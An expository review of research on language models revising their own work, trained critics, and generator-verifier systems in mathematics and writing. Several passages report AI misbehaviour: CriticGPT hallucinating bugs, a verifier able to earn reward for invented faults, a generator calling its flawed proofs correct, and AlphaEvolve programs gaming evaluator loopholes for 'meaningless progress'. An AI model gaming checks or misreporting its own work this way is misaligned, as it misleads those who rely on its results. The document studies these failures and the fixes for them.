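| Replying in a conversation | 47.6% | 19.7% | 32.8% |
| Inventing an acronym | 44.6% | 12.2% | 43.2% |

The researchers judged the outputs themselves, without knowing which was which, but they had also written the instructions that defined good feedback for the model. On school mathematics, where answers were checked against a key instead, the loop raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 92.9% to 93.1%.

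More rounds of revision did not always help. In one acronym task, the model's successive attempts scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25, because a change that improved one quality worsened another. The program therefore kept the highest-scoring version instead of the latest one, which works only if the model's scores are reliable.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. They came from GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Huang and colleagues later showed that a more complete initial prompt worked better than revision on one of the tasks.

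### Revising with and without a list of faults

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, with 34 models and 1,000 problems. About a third of the problems are mathematical, and others include essay questions from the California bar exam and Korean universities. Each problem has a checklist of yes/no criteria, 9.9 on average, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets them all. This is a strict standard, since a model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten criteria would pass only 35% of the time.

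Each model wrote an answer and could then revise it up to four times. In unaided revision, it received no feedback and could stop whenever it judged the answer finished. In guided refinement, it received the criteria its last answer had failed to meet. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed and, for unaided revision, the change in percentage points.

| Model | First answer | Change after unaided revision | After guided refinement |
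|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | +1.8 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | +1.7 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | +2.1 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | −0.1 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | −0.1 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | −0.3 | 30.1 |

Across all 34 models, unaided revision changed the pass rate by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. With guidance, 11 models passed more than 90% of the time. Lee and colleagues write that most open models with at least 70 billion parameters also reached this level, but in their results only DeepSeek-R1 did.

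Two further experiments suggest that unaided revision did so little because much of the difficulty lies in finding the faults. The models could often write a better answer once they knew what to look for. In one experiment, they received the whole checklist without being told which criteria they had missed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% and Llama 3.1 70B 48.2%. In the other, they could receive feedback on only half of the checklist. They fixed most of the faults the feedback identified but struggled with the rest.

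But the checklists may exaggerate this. The researchers used language models to write most of them from reference answers, so a criterion can reveal part of the solution, especially in mathematics. The experiment also does not show how well the models would have done with the checklist in the first prompt, so some of the benefit may have come from clearer instructions rather than revision.

Some models did improve their legal essays without help. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, while the leading reasoning models gained at most 2.5 points in science and mathematics. GPT-5, by contrast, improved in mathematics but hardly at all in law.

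DeepSeek-R1 reasoned less when revising, using 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens in later turns than in the first. In one example, it tried several approaches to a probability problem in the first turn, but by the third it was only confirming that its solution looked consistent. Its pass rate, the share of answers that met every criterion, stayed near 8%, but the share of criteria it met appears to have fallen from about 45% to 33% by the third turn.

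All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the results concern fiction. The checklists measure only whether an answer is complete and correct, so an essay would not score higher for an original argument unless the checklist mentioned originality.

### When exact feedback is not enough

A model that knows what is wrong may still fail to fix it. To study this separately, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models feedback that was always complete and correct. A program checked each text against one of three kinds of rule: an exact number of words, required words in required places, or a combination such as a set number of sentences without certain words. It then listed every remaining violation. The models had eight revisions in which to produce a text with no violations. These are the percentages that succeeded for some of the models:

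| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

The models' average success rates across the three kinds of rule ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%. Model size predicted success poorly: Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better on average than the 70B version.

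The quality of the first drafts did not explain the differences. When Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B revised the same drafts, written by GLM, Llama reached the exact length 85.4% of the time and GLM only 8.3%. Llama even did better with other models' drafts than with its own.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how models responded when the program asked for a particular change in length. Some cut too much, some added too little and some hardly reacted. When asked for anything from ten words fewer to 20 words more, Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the length unchanged. Models that failed often got stuck in loops, producing a draft identical to an earlier one. Deleting the earlier conversation changed how often they escaped from these loops, but did not reliably lead to more successes.

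The strongest models have practically solved these tasks, so for them finding a fault is probably harder than fixing it. For many weaker models, even a perfect critic would not be enough. The rules are also far more definite than most comments on writing. A request to add 12 words makes clear what would count as success, but a writer told that the ending is predictable still has to work out a better one.

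### Ten revisions of the same abstract

People often ask a model to improve a text several times in a row. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repeated revision by having GPT-5.5, with its reasoning mode off, revise 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine-learning conference ten times each. They prompted it to make the writing clearer and more concise while keeping the same technical content.

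They measured each change with the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version into the next. Dividing by the length of the longer version gives

Δ_t = edit distance(V_t, V_{t+1}) / max(|V_t|, |V_{t+1}|)

where V_t is the text after t revisions and |V_t| is its length. Changing "The sea was calm" to "The sea was calmer" adds two characters to make 18, so Δ is 2/18, or about 0.11.

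The abstracts settled quickly. At a temperature of 0, the first revision changed an average of 5.9% of the text and the tenth changed 0.03%. All 50 abstracts reached a point where the model returned the text unchanged, after 2.6 revisions on average. At the default temperature, the average change closely followed the curve

Δ_t ≈ 0.0585e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The first term shrinks by about 60% with each revision. The second is a floor of 0.7%, or about eight characters in an abstract of 1,200. At this temperature, 44% of the final revisions still changed something, usually minor phrasing or punctuation.

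A text that stops changing is not necessarily as good as it could be, because the model may only have run out of changes that it is inclined to make. Wu and colleagues therefore asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare the original, the first revision and the tenth for ten of the abstracts revised at temperature 0. It chose the tenth every time. These are its average scores from 1 to 5:

| Version | Clarity | Conciseness | Scientific style | Technical accuracy |
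|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| First revision | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Tenth revision | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

This is weak evidence of better quality because it comes from ten abstracts and one model judge, and model judges may favour the kind of prose that models write. The style score also rose by 0.6 points with the first revision and by another 0.9 over the other nine, which is odd because those nine mostly made very small changes. People did not rate the abstracts, and nobody asked the researchers who wrote them whether the revisions had kept the meaning.

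### Training models to reflect while they write

Reasoning models can revise their work before answering, but they seem to do this much less when writing than when solving problems. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Write*, compared models with and without reasoning. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, reasoning raised the score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 24.6 to 73.9, but raised the score on WritingBench, a test of general writing, only from 78.2 to 79.1. The models often checked their work and abandoned failed approaches when they reasoned about mathematics, but they mostly planned when they reasoned about writing.

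Liu and colleagues argue that a model could detect many faults in writing, such as repetition, wrong citations and ignored instructions, even if nobody can verify matters of taste. They created training examples in which one model wrote a draft and another criticised it. The first model then restated the criticism as its own train of thought, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that...", and revised the draft. The researchers kept only the revisions that raised the critic's score.

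After training Qwen3 8B on 3,000 of these examples, they used reinforcement learning on 5,000 more writing tasks. Part of the reward depended on the reflections. A reflection earned +1 if it found a real problem, proposed a suitable change and led to that change in the final text. Otherwise it earned −1. The model received this part of the reward only if a judge rated its final text at least as good as a reference answer, so impressive reflections could not raise the reward for a poor text.

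| Version of Qwen3 8B | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 71.8 |
| Trained on the revised texts without the reflections | 76.7 |
| Trained on a larger model's ordinary reasoning | 78.8 |
| Trained on reflections and revised texts | 80.7 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning for the final text only | 82.2 |
| The same, with rewards for reflections as well | 83.8 |

Rewarding good reflections raised the score and also shortened the reasoning by about 20%. The gain from learning to reflect is harder to isolate, because the model trained without reflections had no reasoning to learn from and the one trained on ordinary reasoning learned from different texts. A fairer comparison would pair the same revised texts with ordinary reasoning.

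On a test of research reports, the fully trained model also covered 72.5% of the key points in the source material, up from 63.8%, and its score for contradicting them fell from 2.62 to 2.10. The writing improved while errors fell, which is some evidence against a trade-off between hallucination and quality. But language models did the judging, and the tests did not measure originality.

### Feedback and novelty in stories

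Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Review*, measured novelty. They started from research showing that people brainstorming in groups often produce fewer and less original ideas than the same number of people working alone. They suspected that models that keep reading one another's drafts would likewise write increasingly similar stories.

In one method, three copies of a model play different writers, such as a "Humanistic Writer" and an "Ecological Writer". Each writes a science-fiction story of about 300 words from the same prompt and comments on the other two drafts. Each then revises its own story using the comments, without seeing the others' revisions. The researchers compared this with a single writer producing one draft and with three other group methods. In the first, a teacher advised all the writers; in the second, the writers debated the weaknesses of one another's drafts;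 in the third, they read and discussed the drafts.

The main experiment had Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, write stories from 100 prompts. GPT-4o rated the stories from 0 to 5 on five qualities, including character and world-building. A program measured novelty by finding the most similar passage in about 1,000 classic science-fiction novels and subtracting the similarity from 1.

| Method | Quality, average of five ratings | Novelty |
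|---|---|---|
| One writer, one draft | 3.54 | 0.345 |
| Teacher | 3.64 | 0.393 |
| Debate | 3.74 | 0.424 |
| Discussion | 3.84 | 0.435 |
| Feedback without seeing revisions | 4.00 | 0.441 |

The writers who could not see one another's revisions scored highest on both measures, so feedback from other copies of a model did not push these stories towards the classics. Their advantage over the discussion group in novelty was tiny, though. The discussion group also had no explicit reviewing step, so hiding the revisions may not explain the difference. Testing this would require running the same procedure with the revisions visible.

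A single writer producing one draft is also a weak baseline, since the group method uses about nine times as much computation. Li and colleagues did not compare the group method with the best of nine separate drafts, or with one writer who revised alone. Most ratings peaked after three rounds of feedback, and adding more than three writers lowered every rating.

Nine students rated only the stories from the feedback method, so no human ratings confirm the ranking of the methods. The students' average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.61 and 0.69. The novelty score also has a weakness, because a story can differ from classic science fiction by being modern, odd or incoherent.

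### Critique and novelty in research ideas

Any request to revise gives a model a reason to change something, so a study of critique needs a comparison with revision alone. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?*, included one. GPT-4o read the titles and abstracts of 150 computer-science papers and proposed three ideas for the paper that should follow each one. It then revised every idea twice, with one of four kinds of prompt:

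- a measure of how close the idea was to the source paper, with advice to move further away, stay closer or keep the distance
- a written review by another copy of GPT-4o, which judged whether the idea was a real advance or a rephrasing
- a score for how close the idea came to papers that later cited the source, which the model could not have known about
- no feedback, only "Revise your proposal: write an improved version."

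A program calculated the cosine similarity between each idea and its source paper. A lower similarity means a longer step away from existing work.

| Prompt for revision | Similarity before | Similarity after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the source | 0.766 | 0.679 |
| Written review | 0.766 | 0.703 |
| Closeness to later papers | 0.761 | 0.729 |
| No feedback | 0.766 | 0.722 |

Asking for a revision without giving feedback increased distance about half as much as distance feedback did, and more than two thirds as much as a written review did. Both kinds of feedback had an additional effect, which also appeared in a second set of 150 papers. Without the bare request as a comparison, the whole increase would have seemed to come from the feedback.

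Moving an idea further from its source is useful only if it leads to a worthwhile idea. As a rough check, Aguilar Martín tested whether the revised ideas turned towards the papers that later cited the source. Revealing the title of one such paper turned them in that direction, but none of the three kinds of feedback clearly did so more than the bare request.

It is also unclear how far an idea should move from its source paper. The later papers had a median similarity of 0.620 to the source, so even the revised ideas stayed closer to it. But most of those papers cited the source only as background, and two language models agreed that 3.9% of them continued its work. For the 47 source papers that had a true continuation, GPT-4o's unrevised ideas were only 0.048 more similar to the source than the continuations were. Two revisions without feedback moved ideas by about that much, so further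 critique could move them farther from the source than researchers usually go when they build on a paper. The experiment measured the ideas' novelty, but nobody rated their quality.

Choi and Song (2026), in *Read, Grep, and Synthesize*, tried to improve novelty with a loop much like Self-Refine. GPT-5 proposed methods for 30 machine-learning problems, drawing on summaries of techniques from other papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the literature and rated each proposal's novelty from 1 to 5. If the score was below 4, GPT-5 tried again, up to ten times, using Claude's reasons for the score and the related papers Claude had found.

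The loop rarely ran because most first drafts scored at least 4, including 28 of 30 when the summaries came from a targeted search and 26 of 30 when they were chosen at random. The other six proposals all passed on the second attempt, with average scores of 5.0 in the targeted-search group and 4.75 in the random group. The apparent improvement is large, but it rests on only six cases, and proposals selected for their low scores would tend to score higher on a second rating even if the ideas were no better.

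More than 24 of the 30 proposals in each group scored exactly 4, so the judge's scores gave the loop almost no information about which ones to improve. A higher threshold would have sent more drafts back, but it would not have made the judge better at telling them apart. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether critique makes ideas more novel. It does show that a self-revision loop can stop working because its critic scores drafts too leniently, even when the writer could improve them.

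### The missing tests of variety

Of the three outcomes, variety has the least evidence. Li and colleagues designed their method to keep the writers' stories from becoming alike, but their novelty scores compare each story with old novels, not with the other writers' stories. Three writers' stories could all differ from the old novels in the same way and still score well.

Similarly, Wu and colleagues compared each abstract with its previous version. They describe repeated revision as moving a text towards a form that the model prefers. If that form is much the same for every text, abstracts by different researchers should grow more alike as the model revises them, but comparing versions of the same abstract cannot show this. In the lighthouse example, each of the ten stories could stop changing after three revisions whether or not they had all converged on the same plot.

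In related work on mathematics, Song and colleagues retrained models on answers the models themselves had accepted, and the models' answers became less varied. This result may not carry over to revision, which changes only the text and not the model.

A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether revision makes drafts more alike. Researchers could collect 20 drafts for each of many story prompts and revise every draft separately, once after a critique and once after a bare request to improve it. They would then compare the drafts for each prompt with one another, before and after revision. Blind ratings by people would measure the quality of the same texts, and a comparison with existing stories would measure their novelty, so the researchers could see whether improving one reduced the other.

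## Systems that pair a generator with a trained critic or an outside check

Language models are often poor critics of their own work when they are only prompted to criticise it. Developers can instead train a model to find faults, or use an outside check, such as a program that runs code or verifies proofs. The generator can then propose freely, as long as the critic or check rejects the bad proposals.

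### A critic that invents faults

OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early trained critic, was a GPT-4 model that McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained to review code by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). To get code with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a second model to predict such rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

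CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. But it also hallucinated bugs, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people.

McAleese and colleagues measured how the number of real and invented faults changed together. For each answer, a program generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

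predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

Suppose a short critique has a predicted rating of 2.0 and criticises three passages, while a longer one has a predicted rating of 1.4 and criticises six. With a bonus of 0.1 per criticised passage, the short critique scores higher, 2.3 to 2.0. Raising the bonus to 0.3 puts the longer one ahead, 3.2 to 2.9. Higher bonuses produced critiques that missed fewer serious problems but contained more false or trivial complaints.

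A given critic faces a trade-off between finding more real faults and inventing fewer false ones, but training improved both. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, CriticGPT caught more and made fewer spurious claims than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted those they thought were wrong, the resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented faults.

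### Training a model to mark its own proofs

The Chinese developer DeepSeek dealt with invented faults by training a critic of the critic. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began with a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a mark. Mathematicians had marked a set of proofs with 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier's reward was

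1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the mathematicians' mark and s′ is the verifier's.

Under this reward, a verifier that gives 0 to a proof that deserves 0 earns full reward even if it made up every fault it listed. To discourage this, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, which judges whether the listed faults exist and justify the mark, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's marks remained as accurate as before. The true improvement may be smaller, because the verifier was trained to earn high ratings from this same meta-verifier.

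The generator had a different weakness. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found faults. Shao and colleagues changed its reward to

0.76 × verifier's mark + 0.24 × accuracy of its own mark × quality of its own critique

The table shows the reward when the critique is of full quality.

| Verifier's mark | Generator's own mark | Reward |
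|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model always scores higher for admitting a fault than for denying it, and scores highest for a correct proof. By contrast, the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised give no credit for admitting ignorance.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples to keep finding them. The researchers had the verifier write many independent reports on each new proof and the meta-verifier check the faults they listed. If enough confirmed reports gave the lowest mark, the proof got that mark. If the meta-verifier confirmed no faults, the proof got a 1. This procedure replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training.

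For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each. It then revised the best proofs in response to the criticisms, stopping when one passed all 64 assessments or after 16 rounds. Human experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

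The same model wrote and judged these proofs, so self-critique can work well after suitable training. But its standards came from mathematicians' marks, and competition problems are unusually well posed because someone has already solved them and checked that they make sense.

### Aletheia and the open Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies a similar loop to research problems, using a generator, a verifier and a reviser that all work in ordinary mathematical language (Google DeepMind, 2026). The generator proposes a solution and the verifier checks it for flaws. If the solution is correct, it becomes the final output. If it has minor faults, it goes to the reviser. Otherwise, the generator tries again. Aletheia can also report failure.

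In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia returned 212 answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians graded them:

| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 |
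| Correct and meaningful | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

Of the 200 answers that the mathematicians could grade, 31.5% were technically correct and 6.5% were meaningful. For eight of the 13 meaningful answers, a solution was already in the literature. The other five were apparently new, though three of them solved only part of a problem. The graders handled about 42 answers for each new result. The experts thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself.

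The verifier was still of some use. If every answer it rejected was wrong, it raised the share of technically correct answers from 9% of the 700 to about 30% of the 212 it kept. Nobody graded the rejected answers, and if some were correct, the improvement was smaller.

It wrongly accepted 137 flawed arguments, which a stricter check of the logic would have caught, and 50 sound arguments that addressed the wrong question, often because the wording in the database allowed a trivial reading. Joseph Myers, in a discussion archived by the Lean community (2026), pointed out that formal proof checking would help catch flawed arguments but would help much less with deciding whether a correct result was interesting. The experts' slowest job was searching the literature to find out whether somebody had already solved the problem, and during that search the number of new solutions fell from nine to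 five.

Aletheia did better two months later on FirstProof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' current research. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions. Both offered solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four. By majority opinion, experts judged nine of the 12 solutions correct, and at least one for each of the six problems. (On one problem, two of seven experts thought the proof incomplete.)

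The 75% success rate is far above the 31.5% on the Erdős problems, and the researchers had improved both the underlying model and the system around it. The questions were also new and written by specialists, which left less room for trivial readings. The verifier still missed serious errors. In one case, the final checking step marked a proof as fixable and revised it, but the experts found a fatal flaw in the revised version.

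### Programs that a computer can score

FunSearch, which researchers described in *Nature* in January 2024, and its successor AlphaEvolve replace the critic's opinion with a measurement. The language model writes programs, and a computer runs and scores them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the steps of AlphaEvolve's loop. Suppose the task is to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one, so that all of them touch it and none overlap:

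1. A person supplies instructions, a simple program that places six spheres, and an evaluator that counts the spheres or returns zero if any overlap.
2. The system picks a program from its database and puts it in a prompt.
3. The language model proposes a change to the code.
4. A computer runs the new program and the evaluator scores the result. A program that places 13 overlapping spheres gets zero, while one that correctly places eight gets 8.
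5. The system stores the best working programs in the database and returns to step 2.

The model's claims about its program do not affect the score. If it added a comment falsely claiming that eight spheres is the maximum, the program would still score 8. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that results improve between rounds because the collection of programs grows, without any retraining of the model.

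AlphaEvolve also has to keep its programs varied. If it kept only the highest scorers, its database could fill with versions of one idea, so it balances scores against differences in features such as a program's length and complexity. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), mathematicians mostly had the model write programs that search for a construction instead of ones that state it directly. A single call to the model, which takes a lot of computation, could then produce a program that tries many constructions with little computation.

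The evaluator can have loopholes too. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studies how people use AlphaEvolve, reports "meaningless progress", in which a program raises its score without improving the solution. For example, a program can return an unexpected type of data that the evaluator wrongly gives a high score. Like Aletheia's 50 empty answers, such a program passes the test as written without doing what the test was meant to check.

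### Discoveries checked in Lean

For proofs, Lean can serve as the evaluator. It is a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) describes an agent that resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A basic agent that only alternated between writing a proof and running Lean solved the same nine Erdős problems, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. Much of the success therefore did not depend on an elaborate design.

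AI companies' internal models have since proved much more important results. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function related to prime numbers. In the process, the model raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude wrote a formally verifiable proof, and two of the company's mathematicians validated its paper and wrote a shorter account for experts.

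Anthropic reports that Claude was sceptical of this finding at first and reached the result only after some encouraging prompts. Its own judgement might have led it to abandon a correct and original idea, whereas a formal check is not biased against surprising results.

In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that more than 175,000 modules passed formal checks, including checks by two independent verifiers.

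The next month, Anthropic released Claude's answer to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear transformation of a Hilbert space must map some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. Hilbert spaces extend ordinary geometry, with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions. Claude constructed a transformation that maps no such subspace into itself.

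An independent group reran the proof. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes what the group tested:

- Three separate checking programs accepted the proof, which relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- The formal statement is about Hilbert spaces. This matters because mathematicians found counterexamples for the broader class of Banach spaces in the 1980s.
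- When the auditors removed the word "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, Lean rejected the proof, as it should.

The proof also contradicts two 2023 preprints in which human authors claimed the opposite answer. The checkers established that the argument was valid, but people still had much to do. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the paper and improved its presentation, the auditors compared the formal statement with the original problem, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea wrote a step-by-step explanation of the construction.

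### What a formal check can miss

Comparing the statements is essential, because Lean checks only the theorem someone typed in. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a plausible but false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Someone would soon notice this mistake, since no proof of the statement could pass. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous because Lean will accept its proof.

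OpenAI's October 2026 release of results from an internal model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, shows why readers need to know exactly what Lean has checked. According to Xena, the release contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. For about 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper offers a proof of a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result.

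Checking a large proof also takes computing resources. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had already proved, ran to 13 million lines. The blog's author ran out of memory trying to check it and succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A valid proof can also be very hard to read, and no proof checker tests for readability. Quanta Magazine reports that Claude helped write a paper of nearly 100 pages on a long-standing question about the six-dimensional sphere. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called the paper "so poorly written" that readers would struggle with it.

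### Novelty, error and fields without a checker

These systems show that a generator and a checker together can produce both new ideas and reliable results when checking is easy and accurate. The reliability belongs to the whole system, so the generator may hallucinate as much as ever, and there may still be a trade-off within it between novelty and reliability. But its false proofs do little harm if Lean rejects them.

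The discoveries do not show that hallucination produced the novelty. The surviving candidates were the ones without fatal errors, and an AlphaEvolve program can fail without containing a false statement. A model that made fewer mistakes might have found the same results sooner. Researchers could test this by running the same search with two versions of a generator, one trained to make fewer false claims, and comparing how many verified discoveries each made with the same amount of computation, but none of these projects did.

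Most fields also have no equivalent of Lean. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that complex biology, clinical medicine and social science often lack cheap, clear evaluators with little noise. Kong and colleagues find that AI is strongest on structured tasks with an external check, and that across the stages of research it often produces plausible work faster than it can verify it. The research ideas that Si and colleagues tested took about 100 hours each to carry out, so a loop requiring thousands of such tests would be impractical. The closest equivalent to a checker for a story is a group of readers, who may disagree.
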